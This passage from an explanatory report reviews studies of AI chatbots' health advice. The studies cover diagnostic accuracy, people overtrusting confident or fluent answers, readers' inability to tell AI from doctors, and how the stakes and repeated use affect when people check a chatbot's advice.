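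Not every recent model has made the same progress. DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnosed only 29.4% of cases correctly, and it did 34.5 percentage points worse when it had to question the patient than when it received the information in a single message. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation. A high score on written cases is therefore a poor guide to how well a chatbot will handle a conversation.

Chatbots' advice on what care to seek has improved less than their diagnoses. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel's *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for people without medical training. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests models as health assistants for patients, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two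 other leading models gave at least adequate advice on the level of care in 75% or more of conversations. The two sources define success differently, so comparing their figures doesn't show how fast the advice has improved.

Answers to everyday health questions have also improved, including in the free version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the share of health replies that its automated monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. That is a relative change, so the share could have fallen from 10% to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. Physicians compared replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026, with those of older models. They found that it missed warning signs and failed to ask for necessary context less often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers,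 OpenAI says* reports that the model outscored GPT-4o in all five categories of OpenAI's evaluation.

News reports can obscure this progress because studies often appear long after the models they tested were released. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* found that chatbots were nearly 76% accurate on everyday health questions. In *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries*, Yesil (2026) cites that result as evidence about current models in October 2026, but lists GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B among the models tested. The 76% figure is a reasonable estimate for chatbots of 2024 but probably too low for the leading chatbots at the end of 2026.

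### Why better scores may not mean better decisions

In the UK trial, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario. Perfect medical knowledge could have raised that figure by only about five percentage points, so gaps in the models' medical knowledge were not the main obstacle, at least for identifying conditions.

Bean and colleagues checked whether the usual tests of medical knowledge predict how well people do when using a model. They selected 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on those questions were largely unrelated to participants' results. In several scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

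The researchers also reran the trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The scenarios in which simulated users did well were no easier than the others for real people. This is a reason for caution about tests such as KlinikeBench, which show that newer models diagnose better. A simulated patient may be more forthcoming than a real one, and nobody has to act on the result.

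Breda and colleagues studied people with real symptoms instead of simulated patients. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot that Google built on its Gemini models. For 77.7% of the users who later reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the chatbot's list of five possible conditions had included that diagnosis. Versions that interviewed users about their symptoms did better than one that let users lead the conversation.

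That version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the objection about old models still partly applies, even to this study. The study also scored the chatbot's list rather than what people decided after reading it. When a list of five contains the right condition, the reader still has to pick it out from the other four, and most of the loss in the UK trial occurred at that step.

If a newer chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, but people still used that information only about half the time, as in the UK trial, roughly 50% of their answers would be correct. That is only slightly above the 47% estimated for the control group.

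The calculation may be too pessimistic because it assumes that people would respond to a newer chatbot as they did to the old ones. A model that makes fewer wrong suggestions leaves people less to sort through. One that asks about missing symptoms and puts the most urgent advice first could reduce both kinds of loss. More medical knowledge would not automatically produce these improvements, because they depend on how a chatbot conducts a conversation. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

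Improving chatbots' medical knowledge could help more with the choice of care. The models in the UK trial chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases when they worked alone. Participants who followed that advice exactly would still have done better than the 43.0% they achieved. A newer chatbot that is right three-quarters of the time could help considerably more, provided that people describe the problem fully, recognise which part of the reply tells them what to do, and follow it.

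## Can people tell a good health answer from a bad one?

People in the UK trial by Bean and colleagues were barely better than chance at picking the correct conditions from a chatbot's suggestions. They made their choice after a whole conversation, in which they had often left out symptoms. Participants in other experiments had the easier task of judging a finished answer. They still rated weak answers almost as highly as sound ones, apparently because they judged by length, clarity and tone.

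### Answers by doctors and by GPT-3

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online healthcare platform. Four physicians rated the answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. The journal *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

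One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the tube that drains the air. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help, but "this is not guaranteed", which sounds sensible and cautious if you haven't read the doctor's reply.

The researchers ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant read ten questions with one answer each, drawn from 30 answers by doctors and 60 by GPT-3, of which 30 were high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy. In the second experiment, participants imagined they were the patient and rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

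| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy answers significantly above the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They rated the low-accuracy answers about the same as the doctors' on all three. They were about as willing to follow low-accuracy advice as any other, and the differences could have been due to chance.

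Participants rated the high-accuracy answers slightly higher than the low-accuracy ones on every measure of quality. But the 0.2-point gap in trust is small, given that physicians had doubts only about the low-accuracy answers.

The result is less serious than the title suggests, because "low accuracy" answers were not always wrong. An answer fell into that class even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate. The four also knew that AI had written the answers, which probably made them stricter. When six other physicians rated answers without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. Physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers lower. Some of the answers that participants "overtrusted" may therefore have been acceptable.

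The doctors' answers were also a weak standard of comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors tend to answer questions on such forums voluntarily and were probably trying to be useful rather than thorough. One reply, on how to tape fingers for American football, contains several typing errors. Preferring GPT-3's tidier prose to that reply is not much of a mistake. It is more worrying that participants barely distinguished GPT-3's good answers from its bad ones.

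Shekar and colleagues also warn that poor answers could lead people to seek care they don't need, but the evidence for this is weak. Intentions to seek care did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer, and seeing a doctor after reading a doubtful answer is often a good idea. The participants also weren't ill, and someone who rates "would follow the advice" four out of five in a survey might well hesitate before taking a real tablet.

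In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The labels made little difference overall. The doctor label did raise trust in GPT-3's high-accuracy answers compared with either of the other labels, but had no detectable effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. People may have sensed something wrong with the weaker answers, though a real effect could also have gone undetected. Adding "assisted by AI" to the doctor label removed its benefit.

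### What people take for accuracy

The answers in this study averaged 40 to 47 words, and the three kinds did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score. Participants still found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors'. They rated GPT-3's high-accuracy answers 4.58 out of 5, its low-accuracy answers 4.48 and the doctors' answers 3.97. Ease of understanding may have influenced the other ratings, and it was almost the same for GPT-3's high- and low-accuracy answers.

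Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared answers by GPT-4 and by health professionals, and asked their survey participants how they judged credibility. People mentioned clear language, a visible structure, length and an objective tone, and several thought AI did better on these points than professionals. One expected a professional's answer to be more academic and therefore harder to follow. In the laboratory part of the study, people trusted answers more when they already knew something about the question.

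Length, clarity and good organisation are reasonable ways to judge a person's answer. A doctor whose reply has these features has probably thought about the problem, because writing it takes time and knowledge. A language model easily produces the same features whether or not the content is right.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length and tone of a language model's explanation affect people's confidence in its answer. The models used nine styles, combining a long explanation, a short one or none with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Participants then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

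Readers were most confident in answers that opened with "I am sure", less confident in those that opened with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those that opened with "I am not sure". Longer explanations also increased confidence, but readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, than with nine words stating the answer and the model's confidence level. Current chatbots often write far more than 115 words, so length could have a stronger effect now, although the experiment did not test this.

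Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models explain wrong answers so persuasively. Developers train models partly on people's choices between alternative responses, and people tend to choose longer and more detailed ones. Models also write one word at a time, so once a model has stated an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. They did not test either explanation, but both would produce the same confident prose for right and wrong answers.

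### What the model's own confidence could reveal

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which researchers can use as a measure of the model's confidence. Chatbots don't normally display this number. In their first experiment, Steyvers and colleagues compared it with how confident 122 people were in the model's answers after reading only its ordinary explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

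The researchers scored both kinds of confidence by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie usually counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. In the invented example of 100 chatbot answers, Ruth, who accepts everything, and Helen, who rejects answers at random, both score 0.5, while Omar scores 0.75.

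The models' own confidence scored 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. People who read the explanations scored 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59, respectively. The models' confidence therefore indicated which answers were doubtful about as well as Omar's judgement did, but most of that information did not reach readers.

People also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions right, so anyone expecting their usual performance would have guessed too high. The AUC is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends on how people rank right and wrong answers, not on their average confidence.

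On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose differently, the model had been right in 39% of cases, below its usual rate of about half, so they had some sense of when it was likely to be wrong. But their replacement answers were right in only 33% of cases, since suspecting an error did not give them the knowledge to correct it. For the same reason, when the wording matched the model's real confidence, readers became better at spotting doubtful answers but no better at answering the questions.

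The questions covered general knowledge and the models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to health advice from a current chatbot. However, models still have a limited ability to assess their own answers. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model can estimate well how often it is wrong but still be poor at identifying which answers are wrong. One study it cites found an average AUC of 0.79 for telling right answers from wrong ones across 30 combinations of models and tasks. In an illustration with a confidence measure that was accurate on average, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding more than half of the correct answers. Even readers who could see the model's confidence often couldn't tell which answers to reject.

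### Can people tell who wrote an answer?

People who want to read AI-written health advice more sceptically may not be able to recognise it. In the first experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants guessed whether a doctor or AI had written each answer, and did about as well as chance. They were right 50% of the time for the doctors' answers, 53% for the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for the low-accuracy ones. They rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5 whether they guessed right or wrong.

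Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, tested whether experience or training would help people tell if a medical professional or an AI wrote a health answer. They took questions about diabetes and back pain from a Reddit forum where moderators verify medical professionals. Each of 252 UK adults read three replies, some written by verified professionals and some by GPT-3.5. The researchers had told the model to write as a doctor and had removed disclaimers such as "I'm not a doctor". About half of the participants had the condition they read about or lived with someone who did. Half of all participants received a short training exercise, with examples of AI writing marked up to show repetition and redundant wording.

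Neither experience nor training made a detectable difference. People identified an average of 1.42 of the three diabetes replies correctly, slightly below the 1.5 expected from guessing, and 2.02 of the back pain replies. The researchers think diabetes advice may be harder because it is more complex. With only three questions per condition, the difference between the two conditions could also come from which replies the researchers chose.

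Participants' comments help to explain the mistakes. They noticed emotional warmth in GPT-3.5's diabetes advice 29 times but only once in its back pain advice, and many took warmth as a sign of a human author. They also noticed more personal detail in the diabetes advice, while the back pain replies struck more people as generic or formal. One person suggested that a reply would sound more human if it were to "lose the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". Newer chatbots can do that on request, so a generic style is becoming a less reliable way to recognise them.

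People's eyes may respond to differences between answers that people don't consciously use. In the laboratory part of their study, Sun and colleagues had 40 people read answers by GPT-4 and by professionals, and recorded their gaze, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature. A statistical model trained on these signals identified the true source of an answer 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It also predicted with 73% accuracy whether a person's trust was high or low.

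Gaze was more informative about trust than the bodily signals, none of which correlated significantly with it. People who trusted an answer more looked longer at the label naming its source. Those who trusted it less moved their eyes more around the rating scale, as if they were having trouble deciding. When an answer was labeled as AI, readers' eyes settled more often on the answer itself, although a second analysis of the same data did not clearly confirm this. They may have been reading more critically. The experiment can't show whether reading more critically would help them find mistakes, because the researchers had removed unsuitable GPT-4 answers in advance.

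Recognising every AI-written answer would solve only part of the problem, because the reader would still have to decide which ones were right.

### How well people think they can judge

In KFF's May 2026 poll, 56% of people were very or somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI tools and chatbots. The figure was 69% among people who used AI for health at least monthly and 51% among those who used it occasionally or never. Younger adults, graduates and people with higher incomes were also more confident.

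Regular users may be better judges, since they have had more chances to see a chatbot make mistakes. KFF didn't test this, and the experiments offer little support for it, though none compared frequent and infrequent users directly. In the work by Steyvers and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it. Shulman and colleagues found that people living with a condition were no better at identifying who had written advice about it. Regular users also get less feedback than it seems. Most minor complaints get better whatever the advice, so a user can act on a wrong answer, recover and conclude that the answer was right.

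KFF's results for other sources suggest that people's answers partly reflected how much they trust each source. Eighty percent were confident that they could tell true from false information from a doctor, compared with 77% for family and friends and 61% for social media. Few patients are better able to check a doctor's diagnosis than a friend's opinion, so respondents probably meant that what a doctor tells them is usually true. If so, some of the 69% of monthly users may also have meant that they find chatbots reliable.

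Sun and colleagues measured another kind of self-assessment with a questionnaire on AI literacy, which included the statement "I can distinguish if I interact with an AI or a real human". Survey participants rated themselves 3.81 out of 5 on average across the whole questionnaire. Among those who read GPT-4's answers, people who rated themselves higher had more trust in the answers falsely labelled as a professional's work (a correlation of 0.41), so thinking they understood AI did not make them more suspicious of the label.

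### What a reader cannot see

The obvious check for people without medical training is whether an answer sounds plausible and fits the symptoms. This can catch mistakes that conflict with something they already know. Most people know that they shouldn't eat rocks, and someone in Britain would notice advice to ring an Australian emergency number.

Checking an answer against one's own symptoms fails when the mistake is an omission. Suppose someone whose calf has swollen after a long flight asks a chatbot about it and learns that it is probably a muscle strain, which causes pain, tenderness and swelling and improves with rest. That description of a strain is accurate and matches what the person feels, but a blood clot can cause the same pain and swelling, so the match doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. To find the error, the reader would have to know that a clot is a possible cause and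 that a recent long flight makes one more likely. The answer mentions neither fact, and its wording gives no sign that anything is missing.

A doctor reading the same answer compares it with a list of possible causes learned in training. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians rated completeness separately from accuracy because an answer can recommend a sound treatment but leave out others. Participants also rated completeness, but they had no such list and could only judge whether an answer felt complete. They gave GPT-3's low-accuracy answers 3.77 out of 5 for completeness, about the same as the doctors' answers.

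The ratings of validity give a rough idea of how little such a check achieves. Participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones to be valid. In the notation used earlier, *h* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.87. If high-accuracy answers make up a share *p* of all answers, their share among those that a reader judges valid is

*p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In the original set of 150 answers, *p* was 0.56, which gives 0.58. If people had judged the whole set as they judged the sample, an answer they found convincing would have been only two percentage points more likely than average to be highly accurate. Rejection was more informative, because about two-thirds of the answers that participants thought invalid would have been low-accuracy, but they rejected fewer than one answer in ten.

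Readers' judgments are even less useful when the chatbot is more accurate. If 90% of answers were right and readers judged them in the same way, 91% of the answers that seemed valid would be right. But 78% of those that seemed invalid would also be right, so most rejections would be mistakes.

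## Are people more careful when the stakes are high?

People who can't tell whether a health answer is right can still choose which answers to check. Checking them all would take too much time and money, but without any checks a dangerous mistake would eventually get through. It therefore makes sense to consider how much harm a mistake could do as well as how likely it is. In experiments, people do respond to higher stakes, but often in ways that do little to protect them.

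### When a second opinion is worth the trouble

A second opinion is worth seeking when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the first answer is wrong in a way that matters, and *d* is the chance that the second opinion corrects the mistake in time. *L* is the harm that correction prevents, and *C* is the burden of asking, including travel, waiting, fees and unnecessary tests. *L* and *C* must be in the same unit, which is days of healthy life in the two invented cases below.

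In the first case, a chatbot tells someone with a mild rash that a new soap caused it and that it will clear up. In the second, a chatbot tells someone with a sudden, severe headache that they have a migraine and should rest.

| | Mild rash | Sudden severe headache |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong in a way that matters (*p*) | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that a second opinion corrects it in time (*d*) | 70% | 80% |
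| Harm avoided (*L*) | 3 days | 3,650 days |
| Expected benefit (*p* × *d* × *L*) | 0.42 days | 58.4 days |
| Cost of asking (*C*) | 0.5 days | 1 day |
| Worth asking? | No, narrowly | Yes |

The headache answer is a tenth as likely to be wrong as the rash answer, but checking it has about 140 times the benefit because a mistake could shorten the person's life by ten years. Dividing *C* by *d* × *L* gives the error rate above which checking is worthwhile. This is about 24% for the rash and about 0.03% for the headache, so checking the headache answer is worthwhile unless the chatbot is wrong less than once in 2,900 such answers.

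The speed of the second opinion matters too. If the person with the headache booked a routine appointment for the following week, *d* might fall to 5% and the benefit to less than four days. An emergency department costs more but can act in time.

Reassurance about a possibly dangerous symptom also needs more checking than advice to get help. If the chatbot had told the person with the headache to go to hospital, a mistake would have meant an unnecessary visit, and the person would have got a second opinion there.

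People can roughly match their caution to the stakes if they know which symptoms could be dangerous, but many don't recognise them. In the UK trial by Bean and colleagues, participants tended to choose less urgent care than the case required.

### Advice about eggs and about chest pain

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested whether risk changes how people judge advice and its source. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before surveying 1,502 US adults in July 2025. Each participant read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. One third were told that the advice came from a licensed nurse, one third from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and one third from ChatGPT.

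In the low-risk conversation, a person trying to lower their cholesterol asked whether to eat eggs. In the high-risk one, a person with chest discomfort asked whether to go to the emergency room. Half of the participants read advice that matched common expectations, which was to cut down on saturated fat and to seek emergency care at once. The other half read advice that contradicted those expectations, which was to eat full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates, and to treat the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers treated both kinds of advice as accurate.

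Participants rated the credibility of the advice from 1 to 5. The average was 3.33 in the low-risk case and 3.24 in the high-risk case, a statistically significant but very small drop. Whether the advice fitted expectations made more difference, especially when the risk was high. The published averages and differences imply these ratings:

| | Advice that fitted expectations | Advice that went against them | Difference |
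|---|---|---|---|
| Diet (low risk) | 3.43 | 3.23 | 0.20 |
| Chest discomfort (high risk) | 3.48 | 3.00 | 0.48 |

Higher risk made participants more doubtful of counterintuitive advice, but not of advice they already expected. The pattern was the same when participants said, on a four-point scale, whether the person should follow the advice. They rated counterintuitive advice 0.16 lower than expected advice when the risk was lower, and 0.41 lower when it was higher.

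Landrum and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people rely more on gut reactions when consequences seem severe. If that is what happened, high stakes make people safer only when their intuition is sound. Someone who assumes that a swollen calf means a pulled muscle will feel that rest is the right treatment, so relying on intuition would lead them to doubt advice to go to hospital that day, even though it could save their life.

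The chest discomfort case has another possible explanation. The expected advice was also the cautious advice, and the surprising advice was reassurance. Under the stakes rule, reassurance about chest discomfort deserves more doubt, so participants may have been sensibly careful. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a case where the surprising advice is to get urgent help. The two conversations differed in subject as well as risk, and the researchers did not test clearly wrong advice.

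Participants rated the nurse's advice as more credible than either AI's, with an average of 3.53 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. Risk did not detectably change this gap. But risk probably should have affected whether participants thought the person should follow the advice. If people think an AI is more likely than a nurse to be wrong, the expected harm from choosing the AI over the nurse grows with the stakes, so they should favour the nurse more strongly for a question about chest pain than for one about breakfast. Participants' ratings showed no such difference, although a four-point rating of advice to somebody else may be too crude to reveal one.

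Participants also answered four questions on medical scepticism, such as whether they understood their health better than most doctors do. More sceptical people considered the AI nurse more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse less trustworthy (−0.13). Scepticism had no clear relationship with how competent participants found ChatGPT or the human nurse. These correlations are weak, and the analysis was exploratory. But earlier research links this kind of scepticism to delayed or avoided visits to doctors, so a product presented as a medical specialist may appeal most to the people least likely to check its advice with a doctor.

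### Choosing a doctor when the illness is serious

Before chatbots, most research examined whether patients would accept a computer's judgement at all. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study in which people were more likely to follow a physician's advice than a computer's. In later experiments, people were less willing to book a diagnosis by a robot and would pay significantly more for a human, partly because they thought a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. Some of this resistance has lasted. The University of Würzburg's *Little Trust in Dr. ChatGPT* (2024) reports that people trusted medical advice less if they suspected that AI had helped to produce it.

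Whether people resist AI more when the illness is severe seems to depend on how researchers ask. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, about 210 patients at one centre rated how acceptable AI was for diagnosing and treating diseases of different severity. Average acceptance fell from 3.77 for mild diseases to about 3.3 for moderate and 2.97 for severe ones.

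Robertson and colleagues found no such effect when each person considered only one illness. In early 2021, they asked 2,675 US adults to imagine that they might have either leukaemia, which could be fatal, or sleep apnoea, which disturbed their sleep. Participants chose between a specialist physician and a clinic where AI made the diagnosis. Overall, 52.9% chose the physician. The illness made no significant difference, but hearing that the AI was more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by 48%.

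Patients who rate mild and severe diseases side by side can see that the question is about severity, and most people would feel they should be stricter about the severe ones. A real patient usually has one problem at a time, so the comparison between leukaemia and sleep apnoea is more realistic, though neither illness was an emergency and participants could choose only one opinion.

People who do become more cautious don't necessarily choose the more accurate source. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), 143 German students each decided whether a computer program or human experts should carry out one of six services. Three services had possibly serious consequences, such as reading medical scans, and three had trivial ones, such as forecasting the weather. The students knew that the program succeeded 70%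 of the time and the experts 60%. They earned €4 for a success, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average.

When the consequences were serious, 49% of students chose human experts over a more reliable algorithm, compared with 29% when the consequences were trivial. Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy, because people avoided the better option most often where failure would matter most. The stakes were imaginary, since every student could win the same €4 whatever the scenario, and only 24 students considered the medical scans. But the experiment shows that choosing a human isn't necessarily the careful choice, even if it feels like it.

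People may also prefer humans more for comfort than for accuracy. *Who is more trustworthy?* (Chen, Wang and Qiu, 2026) compared AI and human triage, which means directing patients to the right kind of care. People felt about as close to a very humanlike AI as to a doctor when the problem was less sensitive, but closer to the doctor when it was more sensitive. The study's definition of sensitivity covers embarrassment and privacy as well as severe illness, so the result can't show how people respond to danger alone.

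### Thinking longer about a wrong answer

High stakes might also protect people by making them think harder. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease from "X-rays" of computer-generated creatures. They first judged 40 images alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI that was right about 28 and wrong about 12. One group learned that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other learned that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but only if they were much more accurate.

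The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis when they had the AI's advice. They were no more accurate overall, and they made more mistakes on the images the AI had got wrong. When people's first diagnosis was right and the AI disagreed, the typical participant kept it 42% of the time in the low-stakes group and 33% in the high-stakes group. This difference was not quite statistically significant.

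In Johnson's experiment, people in the low-stakes group who spent longer were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis. That advantage almost entirely disappeared in the high-stakes group, where extra time seems to have neither helped nor harmed. Johnson concludes that high-stakes participants deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer, but the published estimates support the milder reading. The two groups also rated the task as equally important, which suggests that the experiment only slightly changed how much they felt was at stake.

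Participants had little information to draw on when they thought longer. They could look at the image again but could not consult anybody, and they had only just learned the disease's symptoms. A person rereading a chatbot's answer about their headache is in much the same position, and being careful helps them more if it leads them to new information.

People can also respond to high stakes by admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, 843 people were each asked six questions, with or without the option of asking the AI. Half of them gained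 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question.

| | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know", without AI | 32% | 41% |
| Said "I don't know", with AI | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, without AI | 28% | 27% |
| Answered correctly, with AI | 11% | 16% |
| Requests for AI advice (of 6) | 5.27 | 4.53 |

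Having money at stake made people with access to the AI somewhat more careful. They asked it less often, got more answers right and said "I don't know" more often. But they still asked it about most questions and declined to answer only 8%, although answering raised their expected earnings only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. When the AI's advice appeared automatically, as an AI summary does, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 1% to 7% with money at stake.

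Confidence helps explain why the money had so little effect. In another of the experiments, people playing for money rated their confidence at about 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. In terms of the stakes rule, the payments raised *L*, but the AI's answers made people think *p* was low. People who are nearly sure an answer is right see little reason to check it, even when a mistake would mean a large loss.

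Ten cents and film trivia involve much lower stakes than a medical emergency, and higher stakes might have a larger effect. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people who consulted a mistaken AI became less accurate but more confident. Neither payments for accuracy nor time pressure removed the pattern.

### What people say and what they do

People sound cautious when researchers ask about AI and diagnosis in general. Only 17% of Americans said they trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems, according to Society for Risk Analysis research reported by Medical Economics (2026). Despite this general caution, people still ask chatbots questions that call for a clinician. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* cites a survey of Australians who used ChatGPT for health in the first half of 2024. More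 than half had asked it something that would usually require clinical advice, such as what was wrong with them or whether they needed care. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because they may have gone on to see a doctor.

What people intend to do about a particular answer is more informative, but it doesn't follow the stakes closely either. For *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 chatbot replies about five health problems in August 2025. One wrong reply told a person with heartburn to ignore it, saying it was never dangerous. Another told a person with a headache and disturbed vision that the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration.

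The headache was potentially more serious than the heartburn, yet 36% of participants thought the wrong advice about the headache was accurate, compared with 11% for the heartburn. Afterwards, 74% said they would seek a second opinion about the headache and 89% about the heartburn. People apparently responded more to how bad the advice sounded than to how much harm it could do. The wording may explain part of the difference, since the headache reply was tentative and the heartburn reply was absurdly certain. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the replies' accuracy themselves, and all participants saw the replies in the same order.

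Research with people who were actually ill is more encouraging. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Do Mildly Ill Patients Really Need an Offline Doctor?*, studied 676 people with mild illnesses and 205 who were critically ill. Among the mildly ill, those who trusted an AI diagnosis wanted less in-person care from a doctor. The critically ill could also come to trust a well-designed AI, but this did not significantly reduce their reliance on doctors. This pattern roughly follows the stakes rule. The critically ill group was smaller, though, so the study could have missed a modest effect there.

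People who are critically ill usually know it, and most already have doctors. But someone whose headache comes from bleeding around the brain may have felt well an hour earlier. The study is therefore better evidence of how careful people are once they know an illness is serious than of how careful they are while still working out whether it is.

### Why people may check least when it matters most

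Urgency leaves less time for a second opinion and can make one harder to get, for example if symptoms begin at night. It also changes which check makes sense. Comparing a chatbot's answer with several websites is reasonable for a rash, but with a sudden, severe headache it could use up the time in which treatment would work, so the useful check is to call an emergency service.

Fear has less predictable effects. According to *Advice from artificial intelligence*, anxious people are more likely to ask others for advice, and anxiety about technology makes people trust it less. Either tendency could lead a frightened person to see a doctor. But in the two laboratory studies in *Anxiety increases information-seeking in response to large changes*, anxious people looked for more information only when their surroundings changed a great deal. Nobody has shown here that people respond to symptoms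 the same way, but if they do, fear would prompt more checking after a sudden headache than during weeks of slowly worsening breathlessness.

Fear may also affect which kind of trust keeps people away from doctors. Chen and Lu studied mildly ill people and found that trust based on a judgement of the AI's competence usually reduced demand for a doctor more than trust based on feelings. In people with more medical fear, competence-based trust had a weaker effect and feeling-based trust had a stronger one. A chatbot that sounds kind and calm could therefore have more influence over frightened people, whether or not its answer is right.

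Cost can deter people even when a second opinion is clearly worthwhile under the stakes rule. Before their survey, Robertson and colleagues interviewed 24 patients in Arizona and asked them to imagine that they might have leukaemia. They could see an oncologist, use an AI laboratory described as more accurate, or pay $1,000 for both. Most chose only the oncologist. In the invented headache case, a second opinion would still be worthwhile at fifty times its original cost, but the person would have to pay now to guard against a harm that might never happen.

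The chatbot's answer also influences how serious the person thinks the problem is. Experimenters can tell participants that a disease is life-threatening, but someone at home often asks the chatbot because they don't know how serious their symptoms are. If it wrongly says that a dangerous headache is a migraine, the person will think that a mistake is unlikely and would do little harm, so a second opinion will hardly seem worth the trouble.

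## Does trust grow with repeated use or repeated answers?

A chatbot's answer about a headache can seem more reliable to someone who has used the chatbot before, perhaps to ask about a rash. It can also seem more reliable if the chatbot gives the same answer again or a website agrees with it. A good record justifies trust only if people find out when the chatbot is wrong, and agreement justifies it only if the answers come from separate sources. With health questions, people often can't be sure that either condition is met.

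### Users trust AI more than non-users do

In February and March 2026, KFF polled people on how much they trusted AI tools to provide reliable health information. Among adults who had used AI for physical health in the past year, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 18% of those who had not. For mental health, the figures were 62% and 16%.

This gap doesn't show that using AI makes people trust it. People who already trust AI are more likely to try it and keep using it, which could explain the whole difference. Since 29% of adults had used AI for physical health, the figures imply that about 33% of all adults trusted it. If using it changed nobody's mind, 61% of the people who already trusted AI went on to use it, compared with 13% of those who didn't. Such a difference would be unsurprising for almost any product. To separate the two explanations, a survey would have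 to measure people's trust before they first used AI and again afterwards.

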